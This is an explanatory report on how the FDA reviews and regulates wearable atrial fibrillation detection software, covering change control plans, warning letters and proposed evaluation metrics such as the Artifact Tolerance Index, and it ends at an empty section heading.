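A De Novo request costs almost seven times as much as a 510(k), so Apple's 2018 request gave later companies a predicate and also saved them money. The 510(k) and De Novo fees rose by about 10% in a year, and the registration fee rose by 21%.

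The law authorizing these fees expires on September 30, 2027. In July 2026, the FDA announced a public meeting on proposals for the following five years (FDA, 2026). The FDA says the next program would lower registration and submission fees for domestic companies and have foreign companies pay a larger share.

### Questions that reviewers raise

FDA reviewers call a gap in a file a deficiency. The agency blacked out the questions it sent AliveCor in August 2017, but the titles of the four attachments to AliveCor's answer give a good idea of what it asked about: a test report from an outside laboratory, a clinical testing report, and separate verification reports on the band's hardware and a dataset.

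A company can find many likely deficiencies itself by checking the file against the FDA's checklist and the problems in earlier submissions:

| Likely deficiency | How to catch it before filing |
|---|---|
| The file names one predicate but the tests used another | Search the whole file for every mention of a predicate |
| The label claims more than the indications form | Compare them word for word, and check the website too |
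| A test has no pass mark, or the company set it after seeing results | Sign and date each protocol before the test begins |
| The main result leaves out many participants | Account for every person enrolled, and test how much the missing ones could matter |
| Too few people have intermittent AF, other arrhythmias or dark skin | Set quotas, and ask the FDA about them in the Pre-Submission |
| The same people may appear in the training and test data | Compare the participant lists |
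| The claim covers a watch model with no signal tests | Test that model or remove it from the claim |
| A software hazard has no test to match it | Trace each hazard to a test result |

Missing participants are worth preparing for in detail because a company cannot collect their data later. Suppose the company enrolled 100 people with AF, 20 of them supplied no usable data, and the software detected AF in 74 of the other 80. Sensitivity is 92.5%, and its lower confidence bound of 84.6% is above a goal of 80%. A reviewer may ask what the sensitivity would have been with usable data from all 100.

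The company can answer by calculating how many of the missing people the software had to detect for the study to succeed. With 100 people, the lower bound exceeds 80% only if the software detects AF in at least 88, so it would have had to detect AF in at least 14 of the 20 missing people. That is 70%, well below the 92.5% it achieved in the others. The company could then argue that a rate below 70% is implausible, for example because most of the 20 lost their ECG patch in the first hour. The argument would fail if most of them had dropped out because the watch could not read their pulse.

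### When a change needs a new 510(k)

Clearance applies to the device described in the file. A company must file a new 510(k) before it makes a major change to the intended use or any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For other changes, it can keep a record of its reasoning, which companies often call a "letter to file". FDA guidance includes questions to help companies decide whether a change needs a new 510(k). A fix that only closes a security hole generally does not.

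The company makes this judgment itself, and the FDA may see the reasoning only when it inspects the company. That happened with iRhythm, which sells the Zio AT, a chest patch that records a patient's ECG for up to 14 days and transmits suspected arrhythmias during that time. The FDA inspected iRhythm in the summer of 2022 and sent it a warning letter in May 2023 (FDA, *iRhythm Technologies, Inc*, 2023).

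The FDA objected to three kinds of change:

- **Claims.** The FDA had cleared the patch for patients who are not in critical care and do not need real-time monitoring. iRhythm advertised "near real-time monitoring" for "high-risk patients". The FDA considered this a new patient population, because such patients may need treatment within minutes.
- **Hardware and firmware** (the software built into the device). The FDA found that the changes raised new risks and needed new tests.
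- **The algorithm.** In September 2019 iRhythm adjusted an algorithm to improve its performance and recorded that this would not significantly affect any clinical outcome. The FDA replied that the change could cause missed or incorrect detections and that only data from patients could show otherwise.

The last point matters most for AF software. A company can only know that a new algorithm is better by testing it clinically. Under the FDA's reasoning, needing that test is itself a reason to file, even if the company sees the change as an improvement that needs no review.

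The FDA also found a serious labeling failure. The device stopped transmitting after 100 patient-marked events or 500 automatically detected ones, and the instructions did not tell doctors or patients about these limits. Over 14 days, 500 events is about 36 a day, so patients with the most frequent arrhythmias would lose transmission first. iRhythm had received complaints about missing data since at least 2019, including reports of two deaths. The company argued that the limit was part of the design, not a defect. The FDA rejected this because patients were reaching the limit more often than iRhythm had assumed in the design.

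iRhythm had already replied to the inspectors seven times before the letter, and the FDA judged the main answers inadequate. FDA (2024) cleared the changed patch and its transmitter on October 21, 2024, more than two years after the inspection. The clearance letter gives October 15 as the date received, but that must be the date of a late supplement. The file number, K240029, shows that iRhythm filed in the first days of January, so the review took about 290 calendar days.

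The FDA accepted laboratory and software tests for the Zio updates without clinical testing, which is surprising given its earlier comments on the algorithm. The analysis software is no longer among the listed components, so another file may have covered that change. *iRhythm secures 510(k) clearance for Zio device updates after FDA warning* (Philpott, 2024) links the clearance to the warning. But a clearance covers only the changes in the file. It does not resolve the FDA's complaints about how iRhythm handled quality problems, and the agency closes warning letters separately, as it did for WHOOP.

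Other companies have made the same mistake. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA sent Abbott a warning letter in late 2022 over "multiple significant design changes" to a heart disease test, made without new 510(k)s.

### Apple's plan for later changes

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lists the changes a company expects to make to its device, the test each change must pass and the limits the company will stay within. If the FDA clears the plan with the device, the company can make those changes without a new 510(k).

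Apple obtained a plan for its notification feature in July 2023. The software was identical to the second version that the FDA had cleared earlier, so Apple supplied no new clinical data and the review was mainly about the plan. Innolitics reproduces Apple's summary, which allows two groups of changes:

| Part of the software | What Apple may change | Test against the second version |
|---|---|---|
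| Algorithm that classifies tachograms | Move the threshold, or retrain the same network with more data | Substantially equivalent sensitivity and specificity |
| Rule for sending notifications | Change the number of irregular tachograms required or the time allowed | Substantially equivalent PPV |

Apple may not change the type of signal the software reads, the type of output or the intended use. Each update may change only one of the software's two parts, which makes it easier to tell what caused a difference in performance. Apple has to finish and lock each new algorithm before release, so the software cannot keep learning afterward. The test data must meet minimum requirements for age, sex, race and skin tone based on the US population. Apple's 2018 study, which had very few Black participants, would presumably not meet them.

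Apple must compare every update with the second version rather than with the previous update, so small losses cannot add up as they can in a long chain of predicates.

The test for the notification rule seems weaker. If Apple required six irregular tachograms out of six instead of five out of six, PPV would probably rise, so the update would pass the only test in the public table. But at the 79.6% sensitivity that Apple measured in development, the chance that six readings during constant AF would trigger a notification would fall from 65% to 25% (0.796⁶). Apple's full plan may include a check on missed cases, and a company writing its own plan should include one.

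The plan also covers only one product. AFib History uses the same network, but its 2022 clearance included no change plan. If Apple retrains the network for notifications, it has to either leave AFib History on the old version or decide separately whether updating it needs a 510(k).

Apple needs a new 510(k) for any change outside the plan that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. It must also describe each update and the algorithm's performance in its instructions, which it publishes online and in the Health app.

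A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) is worth writing if a company expects to retrain its algorithm regularly and can already specify how it will test the retrained versions. If the company does not yet know what it will want to change, the plan would have to be so narrow that it would rarely apply.

### Reports of harm and monitoring after sale

A company must tell the FDA, usually within 30 days, when it learns that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could do so if it happened again. According to Cardiovascular Business' *FDA warning letter*, iRhythm missed that deadline for the two deaths.

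These reports are a poor way to find out whether AF notifications still work. Users usually do not know when their watch misses their AF. If they later have a stroke, the company can point out that it never promised to detect every episode. A false notification typically leads to an ECG and some worry, which the company would not have to report. An algorithm could therefore get worse for years, perhaps because of a new sensor or older users, without any reports.

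To detect a decline, a company has to actively collect results, for instance by asking notified users to share their follow-up ECGs. It would need about 194 such users for a 90% chance of detecting a fall in PPV from 79% to 69%, using the sample-size formula for a performance goal. These results would still not reveal cases the software missed, and users who share their ECGs may differ from those who do not.

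The FDA has not settled what monitoring it expects. In September 2025 it asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in everyday use, including how to detect a decline.

### What the public cannot see

After clearing a product, the FDA publishes its letter and normally a summary that the company wrote. Anyone who wants the full file has to request it under the Freedom of Information Act, and the agency may remove trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The request for the Kardia Band file has a 2017 number, and the FDA released the pages on January 29, 2019.

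AliveCor asked for "the maximum confidentiality protection provided by law", and the FDA blacked out the clinical report, the usability report, the hazard analysis, the details of the algorithms and the agency's own questions. The public summary describes the clinical study's results only as showing "very strong mathematical correlation", with no figure, and as meeting acceptance criteria that it does not state. A doctor cannot tell from this how many people AliveCor tested or how often the AF result was wrong.

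Other summaries omit less, but often the same kind of information. Fitbit omitted the number of people who wore a patch, Verily omitted its pass marks, and Apple omitted how much worse its second version could be than its first. For the 2023 plan, Apple lists the tests but not the sample sizes or acceptance criteria. Even in its warning letter to iRhythm, the FDA removed the words that would show which part of the algorithm had changed.

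Companies have a reasonable case for keeping some of this secret. A competitor could copy a detection method or test setup that took years to develop, and can already use a cleared device as its predicate under the 510(k) route. The case is much weaker for the number of participants, their age, sex and skin tone, the pass mark and the results, because a competitor cannot build a product from them. Apple published the size of its AFib History study and the limits of agreement, including the limit it had to meet, but kept its code private. The rules don't prevent other companies from doing the same.

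## A proposed guideline for evaluating continuous monitoring

The FDA lets each company choose how to evaluate its pulse software, so buyers can rarely compare two cleared products. In *Reconsideration on evaluation of machine learning models in continuous monitoring using wearables* (December 2023), Ding, Guo and colleagues, mainly at Emory University, proposed a common method for evaluating software that monitors people continuously. Their guideline covers any condition that a wearable can track, but most of its examples involve AF.

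Ding and colleagues wrote that regulators such as the FDA "could benefit by adapting and incorporating our guideline" when assessing continuous monitoring products. They did not explain how the FDA would do this or which part of its review would change. The paper appears to have remained a preprint, and a Czech library catalog lists it as a working paper.

### The case against scoring single segments

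Developers usually cut a pulse recording into segments of about 30 seconds and count how many the software labels correctly. Ding and colleagues argue that users learn little from this score about a product they wear all day.

Software that labels every 30-second segment makes 2,880 decisions a day. At a specificity of 95%, a healthy person with a perfect signal would get 144 false readings a day, so a real product has to combine readings before it alerts anyone. Segment scores don't measure how long AF episodes last or what share of the time a person spends in AF.

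A good score on clean recordings may not carry over to daily life, because the shape of the pulse wave can change a great deal within 20 minutes of a hard workout, and again as a person falls asleep. An average over all participants can also hide poor results in one group, such as older people or people with darker skin.

The criticism applies to Apple's 2018 study and Verily's, but Fitbit and Apple later counted detections or people. Makers of implanted monitors already report results in several units. Some academic researchers, including Taleshinosrati and colleagues, still score short segments.

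### What the guideline asks for

The guideline has four parts: the cohort, the target scenarios, the notification strategy and the metrics.

Developers should describe who took part in the study. The cohort for a consumer product needs a broad mix of ages, genders and races. The cohort for a product aimed at one group of patients can be narrower, but it should still reflect the differences among those patients.

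The target scenarios are the situations where the software is meant to work, such as exercise, sleep and sitting. Developers should justify each one. This would be a major change for current products, because Apple, Fitbit and Huawei all ran their large heart studies on readings taken when the wearer was still. Ding and colleagues count this as a weakness of those studies.

The notification strategy is the rule for turning many readings into one alert. Developers should score the software over longer periods, such as an hour or a day, and compare several rules. The metrics cover when an episode starts and ends, how quickly the software detects it, and how well the software works with a bad signal, all of which segment scores leave out.

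### Comparing notification rules

To compare rules, Ding and colleagues recommend a precision-recall curve. Precision is another name for positive predictive value (PPV), and recall is another name for sensitivity. Suppose a product takes six readings a day and its maker has 1,000 days of data, 20 of them with AF all day. The maker can try four versions of the rule:

| Irregular readings needed for an alert | AF days flagged (of 20) | Other days flagged (of 980) | Recall | Precision |
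|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 6 | 18 | 42 | 90% | 30% |
| 4 of 6 | 16 | 14 | 80% | 53% |
| 5 of 6 | 13 | 3 | 65% | 81% |
| 6 of 6 | 5 | 1 | 25% | 83% |

The curve plots precision against recall. In this example, moving from six readings to five finds eight more AF days and adds two false alerts, which is a good trade-off. Moving from four to three finds only two more AF days and adds 28 false alerts.

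The area under the curve summarizes all the rules in one number, with 1 as a perfect score. One way to calculate it is to multiply each gain in recall by the precision at that point, starting from the strictest rule:

(0.25 × 0.833) + (0.40 × 0.813) + (0.15 × 0.533) + (0.10 × 0.300) + (0.10 × 0.020) ≈ 0.65

The last term stands for flagging every day, when precision equals the share of days with AF.

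This area depends heavily on how common AF is in the test data. If the maker keeps the 20 AF days but only 20 of the other days, and the software makes errors at the same rates, the area rises from 0.65 to 0.94 although the software is no better. *SQUWA* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by the same group, reports areas of 0.63, 0.85 and 0.75 for a pulse-based AF detector on three collections of recordings in which AF made up about 40%, 41% and 15% of the segments. A detector that guessed at random would score about 0.40, 0.41 and 0.15, so the 0.75 is further above chance than the 0.85. If the FDA asked companies for this area, it would also have to specify the share of AF in the test data.

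Like the area under a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, this area includes settings that a cleared product does not use, so a company could raise it by improving a rule it never intends to use.

Ding and colleagues recommend the curve for choosing a notification rule, and it works well for that. It would also be useful in a plan for later changes, like Apple's from 2023, because it would show the FDA how much each permitted change to the rule would reduce sensitivity.

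### Onset, offset and time to detection

Onset error is the difference between the time AF began and the start time the software gives. Offset error is the same difference for the end of the episode. Suppose AF lasts from 10:00 to 14:00 and the software puts it between 10:40 and 13:50. The detected onset is 40 minutes late and the detected offset is 10 minutes early, so the software counts 190 minutes of AF instead of 240.

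The software can measure burden correctly even when it gets an episode's start and end times wrong. If it had put the episode between 10:40 and 14:40, it would have counted exactly 240 minutes. The 40-minute error could matter more than the total to someone who wants to know whether alcohol or coffee sets off their AF, one of the uses Ding and colleagues suggest.

The proposed guideline does not specify how to match detected episodes to real ones, so the errors depend on the matching rule an evaluator chooses. Software may split one real episode into three, which gives three possible onsets to compare with the true one. Butkuvienė and colleagues showed how common this can be with a recording that had eight real episodes and 518 detected ones.

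Time to detection appears in the guideline only as an example of a useful metric, without a definition. The natural one is the time from the true start of AF to the notification. The notification rule sets a minimum for it, which can be worked out from the rules of the three big heart studies as Ding and colleagues describe them:

| Study | Readings | Rule | Shortest possible delay |
|---|---|---|---|
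| Fitbit | Five minutes long, starting every 2.5 minutes | 11 irregular in a row | 30 minutes |
| Apple | One minute long, every two hours, then more often after an irregular one | Five irregular within 48 hours | About 1 hour |
| Huawei | Every ten minutes | More than ten irregular in 24 hours | 1 hour 40 minutes |

The real delay is longer because the wearer has to be still. With Apple's schedule, the first reading also comes an hour after the episode starts on average, which brings the expected delay to about two hours even if every reading is correct.

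The guideline gives Apple's rule as five "consecutive" irregular tachograms, but the FDA's summary gives it as five out of six. The difference matters because, at the sensitivity from Apple's development data, the chance of meeting the rule during constant AF is 32% for five in a row and 65% for five out of six.

A company would also have to decide how to count episodes that the software misses, because they have no delay to include in the average. Suppose one product alerts for five of ten episodes, each after 30 minutes. Another alerts for all ten, five after 30 minutes and five after two hours. The average delay is 30 minutes for the first product and 75 minutes for the second, although the second is better. A company should report either the delay together with the share of episodes missed, or the share detected within a fixed time, such as two hours.

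Some ECG researchers already report metrics like these. *A Deep Neural Network for Interpreting Wearable Electrocardiogram Data in Atrial Fibrillation* reports detecting 113 of 116 episodes of AF or atrial flutter and usually recognizing a change of rhythm in less than a minute. *Clinical performance of an atrial fibrillation burden tracking algorithm* gives the error in burden for each person and day, including the largest error. *VitalAgent* (2026) counts each detected episode once, however many alerts it triggers, and counts alerts outside episodes separately. Its test data contained only 47 episodes in 69 people, so each missed episode lowers sensitivity by about two percentage points.

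### The Artifact Tolerance Index

The most original part of the guideline is the Artifact Tolerance Index (ATI), which measures how well software copes with artifacts, meaning disturbances in the signal such as those caused by movement. Developers first use signal-quality software to estimate how much of each segment is spoiled. They then calculate the detector's performance at each level of artifact and plot the results as a curve. Ding and colleagues suggest three ways of turning this curve into a single number:

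- the slope, or how fast performance falls as artifacts increase
- the highest level of artifact at which the software still meets a minimum performance
- the area under the curve

The three can disagree. Here are two invented models, with their sensitivity at five levels of artifact:

| Share of the segment spoiled | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96% | 88% |
| 20% | 94% | 86% |
| 40% | 90% | 84% |
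| 60% | 70% | 82% |
| 80% | 40% | 80% |

Fitting a straight line to each column gives the slope, and reading between the rows gives the highest tolerable artifact. Dividing the area by the width of the curve gives its average height:

| Form of the index | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity lost per 10 points of artifact | 6.8 points | 1.0 point | B |
| Highest artifact with at least 85% sensitivity | 45% | 30% | A |
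| Average sensitivity from 0% to 80% artifact | 80.5% | 84.0% | B |

The ranking of the models also depends on choices the guideline leaves open. If the minimum sensitivity is 80% instead of 85%, Model A tolerates 50% artifact and Model B 80%, so B ranks higher. If the curve stops at 60% artifact, the average sensitivity is 89% for A and 85% for B, so A ranks higher by area. A company that made these choices after seeing its results could nearly always find a version that favored its product.

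The slope is the weakest of the three because it ignores how good the software is to begin with. Software that finds only half of all AF at every level of artifact would get a perfect slope of zero.

The area is more informative, but it weights every level of artifact equally, and wearers spend more time at some levels than others. Suppose half of a wearer's segments are clean, 20% are at the 20% artifact level, 15% at 40%, 10% at 60% and 5% at 80%. With these weights, Model A finds 89% of the AF segments and Model B finds 86%. A company could measure these shares in a home study and report the weighted figure, which estimates how many of the AF segments the software would find in everyday use.

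### Tests with real detectors

Researchers had drawn similar curves before the guideline. *Ambulatory Atrial Fibrillation Monitoring Using Wearable Photoplethysmography with Deep Learning* (2018) ranked recordings by how much the wearer moved and measured accuracy as it added recordings with more movement. *Log-Spectral Matching GAN* (2021), by Ding's group, compared ways of training an AF detector on extra data. One method did best on clean and moderately noisy signals, but a simpler one did slightly better when more than 60% of the signal was corrupted. *Learning From Alarms* (2022), also by Ding's group, plotted accuracy on good signals against the percentage of accuracy lost on bad ones.

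A newer experiment shows a more serious problem for the index. Sološenko, Vargova and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Photoplethysmogram Artifacts on Uncertainty in Atrial Fibrillation Detection*, tested two detectors on 260,000 simulated pulse signals, each 25 seconds long. One detector worked from measures of how irregular the beat intervals were, and the other was a neural network that analyzed the pulse wave directly. The researchers added artifacts of four kinds, lasting 4, 8 or 12 seconds. These are the results for clean signals and for 12-second artifacts, worked out from the losses they report:

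| Artifact | Interval-based detector: sensitivity / specificity | Pulse-wave network: sensitivity / specificity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94% / 94% | 92% / 86% |
| Device shifts on the skin | 63% / 87% | 40% / 83% |
| Forearm moves | 75% / 83% | 67% / 83% |
| Hand moves | 80% / 79% | 76% / 84% |
| Poor contact with the skin | 81% / 73% | 85% / 84% |

In all four artifact rows, 48% of the signal is spoiled, so an artifact tolerance curve would plot them at the same artifact level. Yet the interval-based detector does better when the device shifts, and the network does better when contact is poor. Which detector ranks higher on such a curve therefore depends on the mix of artifacts in the test data. A company would have to report results by type of artifact or show that its mix matches what users experience. The signals were simulated and the researchers trained both detectors on only 34 patients,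 so the exact figures may not apply to a commercial watch.

The curve can also go up. On the collection with 15% AF, Yan and colleagues found that their detector's precision-recall area increased as they included worse signals. One possible reason is that AF made up a larger share of the poor signals than of the good ones, since signal-quality software can misclassify irregular pulses as noise. The area under the ROC curve, which the 2018 study used, does not depend on how common AF is, so it would avoid this effect.

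Yan and colleagues used the same signal-quality network inside their detector and for the horizontal axis of their curve, so any mistakes in that network would affect both the detector and the test of its robustness. An independent quality measure, or the judgment of people who had not seen the detector's results, would be safer.

Finally, many products give no result when the signal is bad, and the guideline has no rule for this. Sološenko and colleagues tried discarding results that a statistical check marked as uncertain. For the interval-based detector, this removed 36% to 64% of false positives, but with the longest artifacts it also left 26% to 34% of signals without a result. A company that plotted only the classified signals could make its software look almost immune to artifacts, so the curve should also show the share of signals classified.

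### What the 11.6% figure means

To show that current evaluation is inadequate, Ding and colleagues calculated that the notification feature in the Apple Heart Study had a sensitivity of only 11.6%. They took the numbers from a survey at the end of the study. Of 929 people who had received a notification, 404 reported a new AF diagnosis. Of 293,015 who had not, 3,070 did. The calculation is:

404 ÷ (404 + 3,070) = 11.6%

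About one in nine people who reported a new diagnosis had received a notification. This share is good evidence that someone without a notification can still have AF. But it is not the software's sensitivity, because nobody used an ECG to check the rhythm of the 293,015 people. MedTech Dive reports that the researchers wrote that they had not designed the study to measure sensitivity.

Survey response rates also differed between the two groups. *Wearable Devices for Arrhythmia Detection* reports 419,297 participants and 2,161 notifications, so about 43% of notified people and 70% of the others answered. If nonrespondents had been diagnosed at the same rate as respondents in their group, there would have been about 940 diagnoses among notified people and 4,370 among the others, and the figure would be 17.7%.

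Self-reports are another source of error, including those given at enrollment. Healio's *Apple Heart Study publication offers further insights on AF detection from wearables* (2019) reports that 15% of the notified people who answered a 90-day survey said they had AF before they enrolled. Small error rates have a large effect in the group without a notification because it is so large. If only 0.5% of that group wrongly reported a new diagnosis, they would account for 1,465 of the 3,070 cases, and excluding them would raise the figure to about 20%.

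Other errors make the figure too high. People with silent AF who never saw a doctor are missing from the calculation, and most of them probably had no notification. Notified people also got more medical attention. According to Cardiac Rhythm News' *Apple Heart study finds low rates of AF notification*, 57% of those who answered the 90-day survey contacted a health care provider outside the study. Some would have received a diagnosis they would otherwise have missed.

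The timing of the AF is also uncertain. A person may have developed AF while not wearing the watch, or had a single short episode that the software was not designed to detect. Based on the survey alone, the true sensitivity could therefore be well above or below 11.6%. A better test would record everyone with a reference device, such as the implanted monitors used in *Accuracy of the Apple watch for detection of AF*.

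### The guideline and the FDA's special controls

The FDA's five special controls for pulse software already cover part of what the guideline recommends, along with several subjects that it omits:

| Subject | Special controls | Guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in people | Required, with the measure left open | Results over longer periods as well as by segment, and a comparison of notification rules |
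| Conditions of the test | "Anticipated conditions of use" | Named scenarios, including exercise and sleep |
| Bad signal | Proof that the device recognizes a usable signal | Performance at every level of artifact |
| Start, end and speed of detection | No specific requirement | Recommended |
| Mix of participants | No specific requirement | Broad mix for consumer products |
| Software checks and hazard analysis | Required | Not covered |
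| Users' understanding | Required | Not covered |
| Labeling | Required, including clinical results | Not covered, though the authors want users to see detailed performance reports |

Testing during movement would be the biggest addition. A company can currently meet the controls with software that recognizes and discards every reading taken while the wearer moves. This is reasonable for a product that claims only to send a notification when it has enough data, and an exercise test would add cost without supporting any claim. It is much less reasonable for a product sold as a continuous monitor. The FDA could ask for results during movement only from continuous monitors, using the existing wording on anticipated conditions of use.

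Onset and offset errors would be useful measures for evaluating a product that reports episodes or burden. For a watch that takes a reading every two hours, they would mostly reflect the time between readings.

The guideline also leaves out much of what a company needs to plan a study. It does not specify a reference, such as an ECG patch worn for a week, or how many readers should check the recording. The lack of a reference affects the guideline's own metrics, because measuring onset errors in minutes requires a continuous ECG with a matching clock. The guideline also has no method for choosing the number of participants, no minimum performance, no rules for missing data, and no requirement to keep people in the training data out of the test.

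Ding and colleagues could fairly defend the missing thresholds by answering that they wrote a short perspective paper, which they expected others to adapt, and that the FDA's regulation contains no thresholds either. This defense is weaker for the reference and the missing data, because two companies could follow the guideline, make different choices and publish curves that nobody can compare. The researchers wanted the guideline to make such comparisons possible.

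### Other evaluation frameworks

The V3 framework, published in 2020, divides the evidence into three parts: verification that the sensor works, analytical validation that the algorithm calculates the right quantity from the sensor data, and clinical validation that the result is meaningful for the intended patients. Bent and Dunn (2020), in *Wearables in the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic*, describe V3 as a systematic tool for assessing connected health devices, developed by researchers at the Digital Medicine Society and the company Elektra Labs. The three parts are close to the bench, algorithm and clinical tests that the FDA already expects. V3 helps a company find which kind of evidence it is missing, but it does not prescribe a metric for AF.

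The same researchers proposed a "connected sensor label", modeled on food nutrition labels, with entries for validation, usability, usefulness, security and data governance. Such a label could present the detailed performance reports that Ding and colleagues want users to have.

Butkuvienė and colleagues made five recommendations for AF detectors in 2021. Developers should test on a different dataset from the one used for training, with no patient in both. They should explain how they matched the software's output to the true rhythm, and report sensitivity, specificity, PPV and the Matthews correlation coefficient. They should also test the effect of noise, premature beats and similar arrhythmias, and take particular care with detectors meant to describe the pattern of a person's episodes.

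These recommendations are easier to check than the guideline's. For example, a reviewer can compare the lists of training and test patients to see whether they overlap. Butkuvienė and colleagues cite a detector with a sensitivity of 99.1% and a specificity of 98.5% when the same patients appeared in training and testing. With different patients, sensitivity fell to 90.5% and specificity to 79.7%.

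They also drew noise curves for three ECG detectors two years before the artifact index. The neural network lost less accuracy than the others as noise increased, but it was considerably less accurate at low noise, much like Model B in the invented example. They published the whole curves instead of reducing each to one number, so a reader can see the noise level at which one detector becomes more accurate than another. The FDA could ask makers of pulse software for the same curves, along with the share of readings discarded at each noise level.

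## Ways an outside guideline can enter the review

When Ding and colleagues suggested that the FDA adapt their guideline, they left open how it would do so. An outside method can enter the review in five ways, which differ most in how far they bind other companies:

| Route | Who decides | What it demands | Time | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognized consensus standard | The FDA, after a standards body has written the standard | An open process that ends in general agreement | 60 days for the FDA's decision, but often years to write the standard | Voluntary |
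| Medical Device Development Tool (MDDT) | The FDA | Evidence that the tool works for one stated use | About 90 days for the proposal, then no stated limit | Voluntary, but reviewers accept the tool for that use |
| FDA guidance | The FDA | Usually a draft, public comments and a final version | Two to four years in the examples below | Not binding |
| Special control | The FDA, in a regulation or a De Novo decision | A risk to health that the control would reduce | A 150-day goal for a De Novo request | Binding on every device of the type |
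| One company's own use | The company, with advice from the FDA | A written test plan | Two to three months for the advice | Applies only to that company's file |

### Recognition as a consensus standard

Anyone can ask the FDA to recognize a standard. According to FDA's *Recognition and Withdrawal of Voluntary Consensus Standards* (2020), the request has to name the product types the standard would apply to and give a scientific, technical or regulatory reason for recognizing it. The agency can recognize all of a standard or only some of its clauses. It can refuse if the methods are scientifically unacceptable, conflict with existing rules or would impede innovation.

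The FDA considers standards from bodies that let interested parties take part, prevent any one interest from dominating, hear objections and appeals fairly, and reach general agreement. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the engineering association IEEE usually qualify, and a professional society can too if it meets the same criteria.

Once the FDA has recognized a standard, a company can submit a declaration of conformity, a signed statement that its device meets the standard. Under FDA's *Appropriate Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards in Premarket Submissions for Medical Devices* (2018), the company must finish the tests before it files and may not deviate from the recognized text. It usually does not have to send the test data, but must keep them in case the agency asks. Falsifying a declaration is illegal. A company that changes a step can still use the standard,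 but must document its tests as it would without a declaration.

Companies can use a method other than the one in a standard unless a regulation incorporates that standard. The FDA also warns that conformity usually covers only part of a submission. When a standard sets a pass mark, such as a limit for electrical leakage, a declaration of conformity means that the device met it. If the standard only prescribes how to score software, the reviewer still needs the scores.

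### How EC57 became part of the review

EC57, the American standard for testing ECG algorithms, is of the second kind. Its 1998 edition, AAMI's *Testing and reporting performance results of cardiac rhythm and ST segment measurement*, replaced a 1987 document from the same association. Congress gave the FDA the power to recognize outside standards in 1997, and the agency now recognizes EC57's 2012 edition.

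The FDA also used a special control for arrhythmia detectors and alarms. It wrote the *Class II Special Controls Guidance Document* to support moving these devices into class II, and the document includes a section on performance testing. Innolitics describes a 510(k) whose maker stated that its device "meets or intends to conform" to both this document and the 1998 edition of EC57. Today, a stated intention to conform would not be enough for a declaration of conformity.

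Two companies have since used EC57 with different test data to get FDA clearance. The FDA cleared AliveCor's KardiaAI, software that analyzes 30-second ECGs, in March 2019. According to Innolitics (2019), AliveCor ran only bench tests, on the EC57 databases and its own recordings. The maker of a deep-learning ECG product also ran only bench tests, but Innolitics reports that it applied EC57's scoring method to its own database of recordings from the intended patients.

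The standard's original databases are outdated. FDA's *MDDT Summary of Evidence and Basis of Qualification* for a newer collection of recordings describes three of them as dating from the mid-1970s and containing no digitally acquired ECGs.

### The missing standard for pulse software

As of late 2026, there appears to be no published or draft standard for detecting AF from the pulse. The closest is IEC's *Wearable electronic devices and technologies* (January 2024), which sets out tests of how accurately optical wearables measure heart rate. The IEC did not intend it for medical devices covered by its main medical standards. A watch could also pass a heart-rate test and still detect AF poorly, because its average heart rate can be correct even if it gets the timing of many individual beats wrong.

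The IEC's draft ECG standard excludes monitors with only an optical sensor. FDA's August 2026 update to its list of recognized standards, *Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act of 1997* (2026), added no cardiovascular entries. It did add an IEEE standard for describing sleep and physical activity data, so the agency is willing to recognize standards for wearable data.

A document shorter than a full standard might also be enough. In February 2026 the FDA recognized an AAMI consensus report on the cybersecurity of devices that use machine learning (Arnett, 2026). A committee could write a similar report on pulse software before attempting a full standard.

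### Qualifying a tool: Apple's AFib History

A medical device development tool (MDDT) is a method, material or measurement that companies use to assess a medical device. The FDA qualifies it for a "context of use", which states what the tool measures, in whom and for what purpose. FDA's *Qualification of Medical Device Development Tools* (2023) divides the process into a proposal, in which the developer describes the tool and the plan for testing it, and a qualification phase, in which the agency reviews the results. Once a tool is qualified, any company can use it for the stated purpose, subject to the developer's terms, and reviewers should not ask the company to prove again that the tool is suitable.

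The program is free to enter and has qualified few tools. FDA's *Medical Device Development Tools (MDDT)* lists 21 qualified since October 2017, including eight clinical outcome assessments, such as patient questionnaires. But companies had cited a qualified tool in more than 1,000 submissions when only 17 tools had been qualified, Mavadia-Shukla reports in *CDRH Medical Device Development Tools (MDDT) Program*.

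On May 1, 2024, AFib History became the first digital health technology on the list, according to the FDA. Its context of use covers studies of cardiac ablation devices, where researchers can use the watch's weekly estimates to compare AF burden between treatment groups or before and after the procedure. The estimates can serve only as a secondary endpoint, an outcome that supplements the study's main one. They cannot show on their own that an ablation device is safe and effective.

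Apple reused the results for 280 people from the 2022 clearance instead of running a new study. The FDA allows this if the developer has the legal right to use the data. The 36 people who had already undergone ablation most closely matched the patients in the planned studies, but they were also the group whose upper limit of agreement slightly exceeded Apple's 15-point maximum. The FDA still considered the limits clinically acceptable and added that using the tool in ablation studies could produce more data on such patients.

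Limits that wide are a weak basis for trusting one patient's reading, but a study compares averages, and random errors largely cancel out. The standard deviation of the errors in the ablation group was 6.86 points. If a study has 100 people in each of two groups with errors of that size, the watch adds this much uncertainty to the difference between the groups:

1.96 × 6.86 × √(2 ÷ 100) ≈ 1.9 points

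Extra error in one group does not cancel out when the groups are compared. The watch overestimated burden by 1.68 points on average in people who had undergone ablation and by 0.76 points in the others. In a comparison of ablation with drugs, this difference would make ablation look about 0.9 points less effective than it was. With only 36 people, the difference could be due to chance. The FDA sees a benefit in comparing the watch with another way of measuring burden in these patients.

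The agency's summary lists other disadvantages:

- The tool does not establish how large a fall in burden matters to patients, so researchers have to justify their own threshold.
- It gives no start times, episode lengths or heart rates during AF, and it may miss episodes that fall between readings.
- It needs at least a week of data and records nothing while the watch is off the wrist, for example during charging.
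- It does not identify other fast rhythms of the atria, such as atrial flutter.

The FDA typically asks ablation studies to count atrial flutter and similar rhythms after the procedure as failures. A patient whose atrial fibrillation gave way to flutter could look cured on the watch, which explains much of the restriction to a secondary endpoint.

The FDA weighed these problems against those of existing methods. Without an implanted monitor, a study might rely on a single 24-hour ECG six months after treatment.

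### A tool that tests other companies' software

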